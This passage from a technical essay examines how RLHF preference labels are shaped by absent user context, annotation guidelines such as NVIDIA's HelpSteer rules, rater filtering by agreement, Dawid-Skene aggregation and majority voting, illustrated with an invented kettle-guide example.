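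When judges saw the context, agreement between human judges rose by about 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. That was the increase of nearly 9 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B when the chatbots saw the context too. Agreement between the model judges rose by about 3 to 11 points, and all six increases were significant.

The agreement score is the average share of votes that match the majority, with no correction for chance. Three people picking at random would score 75 per cent if they never chose a tie, and 63 per cent if they chose ties as often as each response. Human raters scored 66 to 71 per cent without context and 71 to 76 per cent with it, so even the higher scores show limited agreement.

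The gains were also smaller than the kettle example suggests. By the same measure, three raters in that example would score 76 per cent without context and about 90 per cent if they knew whether the user was reading or listening. Many of the added facts probably did not favour either response. If neither of two pie recipes suits a vegan, learning that the user is vegan will not help a judge choose between them.

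### Changed winners and changed reasons

Malaviya and colleagues report that context can reverse which chatbot wins. Each cell below gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first-named chatbot, then the percentage won by the second. The rest were ties.

| Chatbots | Judges | No context | Judges see context | Chatbots and judges see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
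| | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

The middle results column is the relevant one for preference labels, because the responses stay the same and only the judges' knowledge changes. There, the human judges picked the same overall winner as they had without context in all three match-ups. The model judges changed their winner in two and turned a near-tie into a lead in the third. The human judges' winners changed only when the chatbots had also seen the context and written new answers, so those changes more likely reflect how well each chatbot adapts to a user. Chance may also have contributed, since Gemini's lead over GPT-4o without context was only 40 wins to 33.

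Individual verdicts may have changed even though the totals stayed stable. Each request came with a different invented user, so context could have moved some verdicts towards one chatbot and a similar number towards the other. In the kettle example, telling half the raters that the user is reading and the other half that the user is listening could likewise change many votes while leaving the total close to even.

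Context also affected the reasons judges gave. GPT-4o sorted their written explanations into surface reasons, such as style, formatting, tone and length, and content reasons, such as relevance and correctness. The share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when judges had context, which fits the idea that people fall back on appearance when they don't know what the user needs. However, the human judges had to check each response against every follow-up answer before giving a verdict, and the sorting scheme counted "context adherence" as content, so the procedure alone could have produced some of the shift.

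### Which users the default answers suit

Malaviya and colleagues then examined which users a chatbot's default answers seem to be written for. For each of 12 user characteristics, such as age or expertise, they selected up to 1,000 requests where that characteristic would matter and had GPT-4o answer without any context. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated each answer's relevance for different users, such as a complete beginner and an expert.

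By these ratings, the default answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They also suited Western cultural contexts, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

The researchers asked people to rate answers to 75 of the requests, covering age, culture and income. The correlation between human and model ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. Malaviya and colleagues call these correlations weak to moderate and say firmer conclusions would need stronger ones. The income finding is the least certain, and they did not check the model's expertise ratings against human judgement. Even if the pattern is real, it describes the answers of one 2024 model, and preference labels are only one possible source. The text GPT-4o learned from before any rater saw its answers could have the same slant.

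*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also suggests that leaving out the context does not make a request neutral. The paper examined how language models' reasoning changes with the setting in a prompt. When the prompt gave no setting, the models wrote in a formal, essay-like style, closer to their style for school than for a vlog or Reddit.

### Disagreement about a known user

Between 24 and 29 per cent of human votes still went against the majority when Malaviya and colleagues' judges had about nine facts about the user. Some of those votes were probably careless, and some of the facts were irrelevant. People can also picture the same user and want different things for them. In the kettle example, one in ten raters who imagine a desk reader still prefer the two plain sentences, perhaps because they find headings fussy in such a short answer.

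The formula separates these two sources of disagreement. Two randomly chosen kettle raters disagree 48 per cent of the time. If both knew which user to picture, they would still disagree 21 per cent of the time on average, because of differences in taste or error. Follow-up questions about the user's taste can reduce this further, since a rater who knows that the user wants bullets doesn't have to decide whether bullets are a good idea. Some of Malaviya and colleagues' questions were about how long or detailed the answer should be.

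## Guidelines that settle unclear requests by rule

A project can spare raters much of this guesswork by deciding for them. Suppose the instructions for the kettle pair say, "Assume that the user is reading on a screen." Raters 4 and 5 then have no reason to think about voice assistants, so they switch to response A, and the three-to-two split becomes a unanimous vote.

Anyone who studies the votes later will see five raters who agree, as if all five had preferred A. Majority voting is easier to undo because a project can keep the original votes, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, but when a rater follows a rule against their own judgement, that judgement is never recorded.

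Rules reach raters through written instructions, worked examples, training and answers to their questions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the InstructGPT team as saying that its researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. One reply in such a chat room can decide many later votes without appearing in the published guidelines. An earlier OpenAI team gave raters about 100 comparisons that its researchers had judged.

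### Applying a rule or reporting a view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls annotation prescriptive when raters apply one belief set out in guidelines, and descriptive when they report their own views. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they think a project should choose one, because otherwise its labels will be neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a policy.

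They tested the difference on hate speech by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance.

| What the raters received | How often two raters agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
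| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines cut disagreement from about 26 per cent to 6 per cent. The short definition had no such effect, apparently because raters who were given it still relied on their own views.

Since the assignment was random, the raters with detailed guidelines probably held views as varied as the other raters' views, but their labels barely reflect that variety. Röttger and colleagues could measure the missing disagreement only because other people had labelled the same posts without the guidelines. NVIDIA's datasets don't allow this comparison. Preference guidelines also tend to cover looser qualities, such as clarity, so they probably remove less disagreement than a detailed hate speech policy does.

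No guidelines cover every case, and raters use their own judgement in the gaps. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, describe a way to find those gaps early. For each of seven classification tasks, ten raters first labelled about 50 items. The team collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and rewrote the guidelines. Five raters then labelled each of 1,500 items. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 on a medical privacy task to 0.84 on sorting billing scenarios, so a lot of disagreement remained on some tasks.

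Ke and colleagues say that the process leaves only disagreement caused by genuine difficulty. This is hard to verify because the team had to decide which early disagreements came from unclear rules and which from real differences in judgement. If the team mistook a difference in judgement for an unclear rule, the rewritten guidelines would have removed that disagreement.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that projects usually lose the link between a label and the guideline behind it, and proposes that raters record which guidelines they applied to each item. In the kettle example, some votes for A would then carry the note "formatting rule". The note would identify the labels to revisit if the rule changed, but not what the rater would have chosen without the rule.

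### Three roles for a rater

Whether a rule removes anything worth keeping depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- As an extension of the designers, a rater tries to give the verdict that the designers would have given if they had had the time.
- As a source of evidence, a rater tells the designers something they could not simply decide for themselves. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what the public thinks.
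- As an authority, a rater belongs to a representative group that has a right to help decide how the system behaves. The designers cannot dismiss a vote just because they disagree with it.

Suppose the designers had in mind someone at a screen, and rater 4 votes for response B, which is two plain sentences. The right reaction to that vote is different for each role.

| Role | What the vote for B means | What the designers should do |
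|---|---|---|
| Extension | Rater 4 misjudged what the designers want | Overrule the vote and clarify the instructions |
| Evidence about a fact | Rater 4 may have spotted an error in A | Look for the error |
| Evidence about public taste | Some people prefer B | Record what share of people do |
| Authority | A representative of the public wants B | Count the vote under a fair procedure |

Coyne argues that a project should check agreement between raters only when they are copying the designers' judgement or reporting a fact, because agreement then suggests that they are getting it right. There is no particular reason to expect raters to agree when they are reporting public taste or exercising authority.

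Real projects mix the roles. Coyne treats InstructGPT as an example of extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Yet in one instruction, they told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose standard to use. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which fits the evidence role. But they also discussed hard cases with the raters on Slack, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' independent judgement.

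Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low. One rater may be guessing at company policy while another reports a personal taste. Their votes look the same in the dataset, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a dissenting vote was a mistake.

### What NVIDIA told its raters

NVIDIA has published its guidelines for three related datasets, so readers can see how the rules settle unclear requests. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes a worked example in which the user supplies a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" One response is just "No", and the other gives the same answer in a full sentence.

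Scores run from 0 to 4. Both responses get 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence, but "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and the sentence gets 3. The only other differences are in wordiness and complexity of language, so the sentence apparently lost a point for being longer than necessary. That is defensible, since the user asked for a yes or a no. But raters generalise from examples, and some may have gone on to mark down full sentences where the user had not asked for a one-word answer. Someone using a voice assistant might well prefer the sentence, because it confirms that the assistant heard the question correctly.

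The HelpSteer2 team and its vendor, Scale AI, also had to decide during collection how raters should score helpfulness when a request was unclear. The paper does not report what they decided. According to the published guidelines, the best response may sometimes be a clarifying question, but this helps only if one of the two responses contains one. If both answer directly, the rater still has to choose an interpretation or follow the vendor's ruling.

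Quadratic-weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after improvements that included these clarifications. Other changes could explain much of the gain, since the team also kept only the three closest scores for each response, added reviews and removed some raters' work.

### Formatting as a tie-breaker

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters to put following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If the user had not asked for a particular format, raters were to prefer the response with better formatting. NVIDIA also wanted the vendor's tool to display Markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for layout, as finished headings, lists and tables, so raters saw what a user would see on screen.

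Both kettle responses are correct and do what the user asked, so raters must choose between them on formatting. A rater could argue that two sentences need no headings, since the guidelines refer to formatting that is appropriate for the response. But a worked example on photosynthesis favors the response with more formatting. There, a longer response with numbered and bulleted lists beats three short paragraphs, and the model justification cites its style and formatting as well as its extra facts. NVIDIA did tell raters to prefer the shorter response, but only when the two are equal in every other respect.

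The team reports that its guidance directed raters towards substance. When a language model classified the raters' written justifications, it found stylistic factors in only 5.9 per cent. But "stylistic" refers to tone, such as whether a response was friendly, engaging or persuasive. The classifier found comments on structure in 13.5 per cent of justifications and on conciseness in 19.7 per cent, and the team grouped these with the qualities it had asked raters to judge. The 5.9 per cent figure therefore leaves out comments on layout and length, which were much more common.

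The analysis also appears to use one justification per pair, from a rater whose vote matched the aggregate label. If so, it leaves out the reasons of raters who disagreed. Because no group worked under different guidelines, the analysis cannot show that the guidance caused the low figure.

### The assumed user in HelpSteer3-Preference

The guidelines for NVIDIA's 2025 dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, are more explicit about the user. The last column of the table below gives examples of people each rule might serve badly.

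| Rule for raters | Who might want something else |
|---|---|
| Generally prefer a response that lists, tables or paragraphs make more readable | Someone listening to the answer |
| Mark down a highly technical answer that an average adult would struggle with, if a simpler one was possible | A specialist |
| Assume that the user is fluent in English | Someone who reads only Chinese |
| Check that code has enough comments | An experienced programmer who finds them distracting |

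Because of the assumption about English, an English answer to a Chinese request loses two points for clarity on a five-point scale, while a Japanese answer loses four.

Wang and colleagues also gave raters a checkbox for responses that should have addressed an ambiguity in the request. Raters could tick it only if the omission made the response confusing or misleading, not if the response followed a natural interpretation. Reading on a screen is a natural interpretation of the kettle question, so raters could not tick the box for response A. Under the ranking rules, a response that addresses an ambiguity should generally win, but again this matters only if one of the responses does so.

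The written justifications could have preserved some of what the votes leave out, but raters had to open with a set sentence naming the better response and avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". These rules make the text more uniform, but they also discourage a rater from explaining a vote by writing "I pictured someone listening". A rater could still write that response B suits a listener, within the usual limit of 50 words.

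Some evidence suggests that the guidelines changed what raters paid attention to. Words about length or detail appear in 38 per cent of justifications for coding requests, compared with 31 per cent for general requests. The team attributes the difference to its instruction about code comments. Responses to coding requests were also about a fifth longer on average, which may explain part of the difference.

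### Two vendors and one scale

Raters can also learn habits that no published guideline mentions. Scale AI supplied raters for the general, science and coding parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and Translated supplied them for the multilingual part. Labels from Scale AI's raters cluster around −2 and +2, meaning that one response is "better", while labels from Translated's raters cluster around zero. The NVIDIA team suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger verdicts.

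The team also suggests that the multilingual requests may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses, because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations. But the source of the requests cannot explain the pattern alone, because the coding requests also came from ShareGPT and Scale AI's raters still gave strong verdicts on them. The vendor cannot explain it alone either, because Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels cluster around zero.

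If vendor training did contribute, it would also affect the reward model, because NVIDIA gives stronger labels more weight in training. A vendor that encourages firm verdicts would therefore give its raters more influence over the model.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's public rules

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. In the first draft, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the company said it intended to use the document as guidelines for raters. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, though parts of it came from documents the company had used for RLHF. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the draft's defaults included being thorough but efficient within length limits, asking clarifying questions when necessary, and supporting the different needs of chat and programmatic use (where software receives the answer). When OpenAI announced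 an updated version, it said the document gave default guidance on formatting and delivery, and mentioned bullet points, code snippets and voice conversations.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour and a target for training and evaluation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it. Neither source shows that raters work from the Model Spec today.

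Anthropic wrote its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, mainly for Claude and is not known to give it to raters either. But rules can shape preference labels without raters. In Constitutional AI, a technique Coyne also discusses, a language model compares responses by applying written principles.

In a published system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation, Anthropic has Claude suggest, where relevant, that users specify the length or format they want. This lets users choose for themselves, but only if they know what to ask for.

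### The case for a rule, and for naming its condition

A company has good reasons to settle some questions by rule. Customers expect a product to behave consistently, and raters won't produce consistent labels if each follows their own taste. Under a prescriptive approach, according to Röttger and colleagues, disagreement also becomes useful for quality control, because it means someone misapplied a guideline or the guideline was inadequate. People outside the project can also read the guidelines and challenge them. Rules may also remove disagreement that isn't about the responses, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people often interpret the same question differently.

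Coyne thinks raters should usually act as extensions of the designers on matters of style. No fact determines whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. The company also remains responsible. Coyne allows that raters may know more than the designers about what customers like, in which case the designers should treat the raters' views as evidence too.

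This argument works well for tone but less well for layout, because a company can decide how its chatbot should sound but not whether a list makes sense when read aloud.

A rule can allow for this by stating when it applies. For example, the guidelines could say, "On a screen, use headings for instructions with several parts. In a voice product, don't use lists." The policy would still be consistent and open to inspection, and it would suit more kettle owners than giving everyone A.

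The training data would then have to record which product each label is for. Otherwise the reward model would average over the two products, as it does whenever context is missing.

Conditions also make guidelines longer. Röttger and colleagues note that raters need more training and more time per item when guidelines are long and complex, and mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines. A project would do best to name only the few conditions that often change which response is better, such as whether the user is reading or listening.

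### Declared and undeclared defaults

A default is declared if people outside the project can find out what it assumes and when it applies. NVIDIA's assumption that users are fluent in English meets this test because it appears in the published guidelines, so anyone can object to it.

The assumption that users are looking at a screen is only partly declared, because readers have to infer it from the formatting rule and the instruction to display Markdown. The HelpSteer2 ruling on unclear requests is undeclared, because only the team and its vendor know what it was. If Scale AI did train its raters to give firm verdicts, that default was hidden even from its customer, which could only guess at it from the labels.

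A declared rule and an undeclared one can produce identical labels, but later developers can more easily find and recheck the labels that depend on a declared rule. Someone building a voice assistant can read NVIDIA's formatting rule, use the justifications to find pairs decided on formatting, and have listeners judge those pairs again. If the same preference had come from a ruling in a chat room, the developer might not discover it until the assistant started reading bullet points aloud.

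## Removing raters who depart from consensus

Some raters will keep voting differently from their colleagues, however clear the guidelines are. They may be careless, or they may see the task differently. Projects often decide which by checking how often a rater agrees with the others. A rater who agrees too rarely may fail the hiring test, lose their place on the project or have their votes count for less.

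### What careless raters cost

Projects have good reason to check raters' work, because raters paid per task can earn more by answering without reading. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets that recorded known spammers, meaning people who had failed quality checks. Spammers made up 19 of 123 raters (15 per cent) in a dataset on chatbot safety and 40 of 207 (19 per cent) in a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

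Suppose 90 per cent of attentive raters prefer one response, but a fifth of the pool clicks at random. The recorded preference falls to 82 per cent, and the score gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns falls from 2.2 to 1.5. The distortion is worse if the careless raters all use the same shortcut, such as always picking the longer response. When attentive raters are evenly split, the longer response then wins by 60 to 40, so the labels show a preference for length that none of the attentive raters has. Removing the careless raters makes the labels reflect everyone else's preferences more accurately, including those of minorities.

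### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

OpenAI's early projects selected raters partly for agreement with its own staff. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), trainees compared summaries and, for some pairs, immediately learned which one the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept trainees who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared candidates' rankings of responses with the researchers' own and, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used 75 per cent agreement as a soft cutoff.

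The researchers were not a very steady yardstick. In the summarisation project they agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time, so some of them might have struggled to pass a 75 per cent test marked by a colleague. (The two projects involved different tasks, so this is only suggestive.)

It is also unclear how much the screening achieved. A second group of InstructGPT raters, hired without a screening test, agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened group. The summarisation team found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not improve its reward model, but those workers had already passed an entry test, which had probably excluded the worst candidates.

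Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Coyne, say they banned a few people from HH-RLHF for very poor work but did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checks. In Coyne's terms, removing raters who diverge from the designers suits the extension role, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn what the community thinks.

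### Questions with fixed answers

Many projects also include questions with known answers. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, the researchers judged about 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same comparisons to every rater and monitored how often the verdicts matched. The final agreement rate was 74 per cent.

This works well when the right answer does not depend on the user. If one kettle guide recommends adding bleach, a rater who prefers it has missed something, whichever user they had in mind. The original kettle pair would be a bad test question, because a researcher who pictures a user at a desk would mark every vote for the two plain sentences as a mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), from an earlier OpenAI project, acknowledged that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, and that low agreement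 made it harder for Scale AI to check its workers.

Projects often combine several filters. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a study in which people rated explanations of a model's predictions, excluded anyone who failed more than one attention check or gave every explanation the same score. It also excluded two people who had never flagged an error, then dropped the explanations on which the remaining raters disagreed most. Failing two attention checks is good evidence of carelessness, but never flagging an error is weaker evidence because a lenient rater might also flag none.

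It is hard to know how common such filters are. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often omitted how raters were trained, how disputes were settled and how much the raters agreed.

### One hundred raters

This invented example shows how filtering raters by agreement can affect careful ones. Of 100 raters, 70 always picture a user at a desk and 30 always picture a user of a voice assistant. The two users need different responses on half of the preference pairs and the same response on the other half. Every rater votes for the wrong response for the user they picture 10 per cent of the time.

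The consensus on each pair is the response that most of the 100 raters choose. When the two users need different responses, about 66 raters choose the desk reader's, which becomes the consensus. Desk raters match the consensus on about 90 per cent of all pairs. Voice raters match it on 90 per cent of the pairs where the user makes no difference but only 10 per cent of the rest, an average of 50 per cent.

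| Rater | Matches the consensus | Repeats own verdict when the responses swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures a desk reader | 90% | 82% |
| Pictures a voice user | 50% | 82% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks on the left | 50% | 0% |

Agreement with the consensus alone can't distinguish a careful voice rater from someone clicking at random, but repeated items can. A voice rater who is right 90 per cent of the time will give the same verdict twice on 82 per cent of repeated items, either by being right both times or wrong both times (0.9² + 0.1²).

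Suppose the project removes every rater who matches the consensus less than 75 per cent of the time. This removes all 30 voice raters. Agreement between two randomly chosen raters rises from 68 to 82 per cent, and plain kappa rises from 0.37 to 0.64 (if each response wins half the time), although nobody has become more careful.

The removal also changes the labels. With three votes per pair, it reduces the voice user's response from winning about 27 per cent of the pairs on which the users differ to winning about 3 per cent.

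A hiring test can have the same effect before any voting starts. If researchers label 20 randomly chosen pairs with a desk reader in mind and require candidates to match at least 15 of those labels, about 99 per cent of desk raters pass, compared with about 2 per cent of voice raters. The finished dataset then contains almost no record of the voice raters' disagreement.

The example assumes that each rater pictures the same user every time. If every rater instead pictured a voice user on a random 30 per cent of pairs, they would all match the consensus about 78 per cent of the time, and no group would stand out for removal. Real raters probably fall between these two cases.

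### Dawid and Skene's method

A project can also keep all its raters and give some of their votes less weight. The classic way to do this comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the true answer. With two possible answers, A and B, the method works like this:

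1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's votes with the provisional answers to build an error table, which records how often the rater votes A when the answer is A and how often when it is B.
3. Use everyone's votes and error tables to work out how probable each answer is for each item.
4. Rebuild the error tables from those probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle. Then give each item its more probable answer.

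In the third step, the odds of A against B come from

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} + \sum_j \log\frac{P(v_j \mid A)}{P(v_j \mid B)}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the shares of items whose answer is A or B, $v_j$ is rater $j$'s vote, and the probabilities in the sum come from that rater's error table. A vote counts for a lot if the rater would rarely have cast it had the other answer been true.

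A model that accounts for each rater's errors and how common each category is can favour a dissenting rater over the majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The model gives category 2 a probability of 89 per cent, because that category is four times as common as category 1 and the third rater seldom chooses it by mistake.

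But the method assumes that every item has one true answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the aim as estimating each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". That condition usually holds when dentists check a tooth for decay, but it fails when the better answer to a question about a kettle depends on who is asking.

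Applied to the 100 raters, the method treats the desk reader's response as the truth. If A and B are each correct equally often, a voice rater's error table has 50 per cent in every cell, so their vote multiplies the odds by one and has no effect. Passonneau and Carpenter explain that the method should treat a spammer this way when the spammer's answers are unrelated to the truth. Each desk rater's vote multiplies the odds by nine. If the five kettle raters came from this pool, their three-to-two split would become odds of 729 to 1 in favour of the guide with headings and bullets.

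If the two users needed different responses on four out of five pairs, voice raters would match the supposed truth only 26 per cent of the time, and the method would count their votes for B as evidence for A.

### Whom the filters remove

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) ran a simulation much like this example. They created 150 raters, assigned 80 per cent to a majority and 20 per cent to a minority, and sampled five votes on each of 500 items. They varied how often the two groups truly disagreed and how often raters answered at random.

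Five standard methods, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's, recovered the majority's answers well. They got the minority's answers wrong more often as the two groups disagreed more, which was inevitable because a single answer cannot be right for groups who want different things.

Ivey and colleagues tested how well MACE, which assumes that a rater either gives the true answer or spams, estimates rater quality. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the raters' real reliability, compared with 0.81 for the researchers' own method, which allows each group its own true answer. They warn that a project using a standard method could mistake good raters who disagree for poor ones. Their alternative requires information on which group each rater belongs to, and preference datasets do not record which user a rater pictured.

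Fleisig and colleagues tested filters on data from real people. Of the 22 datasets they considered, they could use only the two that had both individual votes and surviving records of known spammers. They rejected HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, among others, because neither identifies any spammers. The best available evidence therefore concerns safety judgements and survey answers, not judgements of helpfulness, length or layout.

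The researchers ranked raters by average kappa with the others, by MACE, and by CrowdTruth, which scores agreement but allows for ambiguous items. Then they removed raters from the bottom of each ranking. The filters did best when they removed only the lowest 2 to 4 per cent. When they removed more than about 5 per cent, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters.

On the survey, no filter at any cutoff classified raters more accurately than removing nobody. Accuracy improves only when a filter removes more spammers than honest raters, so at least half of the people removed at each cutoff were honest. On the safety data, kappa and MACE were more accurate than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10 per cent of raters, but CrowdTruth soon became less accurate.

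The filters performed poorly because most spammers voted much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. The two filters based on agreement failed to catch simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer.

In preference data, someone who always picks the longer response without reading either one might escape removal in the same way. If the consensus favours the longer response on 65 per cent of pairs, this person matches it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the careful voice rater. A filter could then keep this person and remove the voice rater. This is an extrapolation, since Fleisig and colleagues did not test judgements of length.

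Their spammer records may also contain mistakes. The records came from manual checks that used attention tests, voting behaviour and other data. Since the filters also use voting behaviour, this overlap should, if anything, have made the filters look better.

### HelpSteer2's rising agreement

Wang and colleagues report that the final version of HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's preference dataset, excludes about half of all annotations collected. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses for the vendor, Scale AI. At least two people then reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed work by raters whom it considered "untrusted" or whose agreement with others was consistently low.

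That half also includes votes the team trimmed within a pair and whole pairs it dropped. Responses had 3.41 raters on average. The team kept three per response and later dropped about 10 per cent of samples. If the average describes the data before trimming, these two steps would remove only about a fifth of the annotations they were applied to. Reviews and the removal of raters would then account for roughly a third of everything collected.

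Agreement rose at each stage, as measured by quadratic-weighted kappa.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping pairs | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The last row shows the effect of selection alone. The team dropped a pair if raters' helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than two points. This raised kappa for helpfulness by 0.085 without any new ratings. Kappa for correctness rose almost as much, because the two scores are very closely related. Kappa for complexity and verbosity, which the filter did not use, rose by only about 0.01.

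The earlier rise is harder to interpret because the team clarified the guidelines, conducted reviews, removed raters and trimmed votes between the first two rows. The clearer guidelines may have resolved real confusion, such as whether a coherence score should consider earlier turns of the conversation. But removing people for low agreement automatically raises agreement, as it did with the 100 raters. To separate the effects, the team could have given the clarified guidelines to new raters and measured their agreement before removing anyone.

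Wang and colleagues did this filtering because their early experiments suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 per cent on the Reward Bench test after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1 per cent after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response.

The newer dataset also contained responses from stronger models, so the filtering may explain only part of the result. Because Reward Bench counts one response in each pair as correct, a reward model that no longer reflected a minority's preferences could still score very well on it.

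### Checking raters before removing them

A project can check whether its low-agreement raters agree with each other. In the 100-rater example, two voice raters give matching verdicts on 82 per cent of pairs, while two random clickers do so on 50 per cent. The check needs no extra annotation if the raters have judged enough of the same items. In HelpSteer2 they rarely had, so the check would have been difficult there. The small overlap also made a rater's agreement score depend heavily on which other raters judged the same items.

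Checking raters with repeated items does not require any overlap between raters. With 20 repeats in swapped order and a pass mark of 14, about 5 per cent of the voice raters would fail and about 6 per cent of the random clickers would pass. But real raters may be less consistent. ChatGPT users judging answers to their own questions repeated only 68 per cent of their verdicts, and nearly half of raters with that level of consistency would fail the same test. Ghafouri and colleagues' proposal to discount inconsistent raters carries the same risk. A project would need to use more repeats or treat a low score as a reason to look further.

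Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as how long a rater spends on each item and whether they correctly answer unambiguous questions. A careful rater with a sincere minority view should pass both checks. Projects should also keep the votes of raters they remove, marked as excluded. When Fleisig and colleagues asked other teams for their unfiltered data, they found that the responses of raters removed as spammers had often been lost, so nobody could check whether those raters were spammers.

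## Majority voting and averaging

After a project has decided whose votes count, it usually combines the votes on each preference pair into one label. It can take the majority verdict or average the scores. The five kettle raters voted −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. Response A, the guide with headings and bullets, wins the majority vote three to two, but the average is zero, which makes the pair a draw. Neither label records that two raters clearly preferred the plain sentences because they pictured someone listening.

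### When a majority is right

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems*, he considered a group choosing between two options, such as guilty and innocent. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct option, and the votes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

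Suppose that the kettle guide recommends bleach and that each rater has an 80 per cent chance of noticing this and choosing the other response. A majority of three raters is then right 90 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 94 per cent. (If all five skim the same paragraph, their mistakes are no longer independent and the extra raters help less.)

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct for the whole group. That is true in the bleach example but not for the original kettle pair, where the raters were answering for different users. A philosophical survey, also called *Jury theorems*, places these theorems within a view of democracy in which voting is meant to track the truth, which is a different goal from representing people's preferences fairly.

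A project could restore a single correct answer by specifying who the user is, but the competence assumption may then fail, because a rater may be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the user is listening, so the plain sentences are correct. In the earlier example, most raters imagined a desk reader, and a randomly chosen rater picked the plain sentences only 40 per cent of the time. Each extra pair of raters makes the majority less likely to pick them, and the chance falls from 32 per cent with five raters to 15 per cent with 25.

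### From a 60/40 split to near-certainty

Majority voting also changes what the reward model learns about the size of a split. Suppose thousands of pairs offer the same choice as the kettle pair, and a new random group of raters judges each one. In every pair, 60 per cent of all possible raters would choose the guide.

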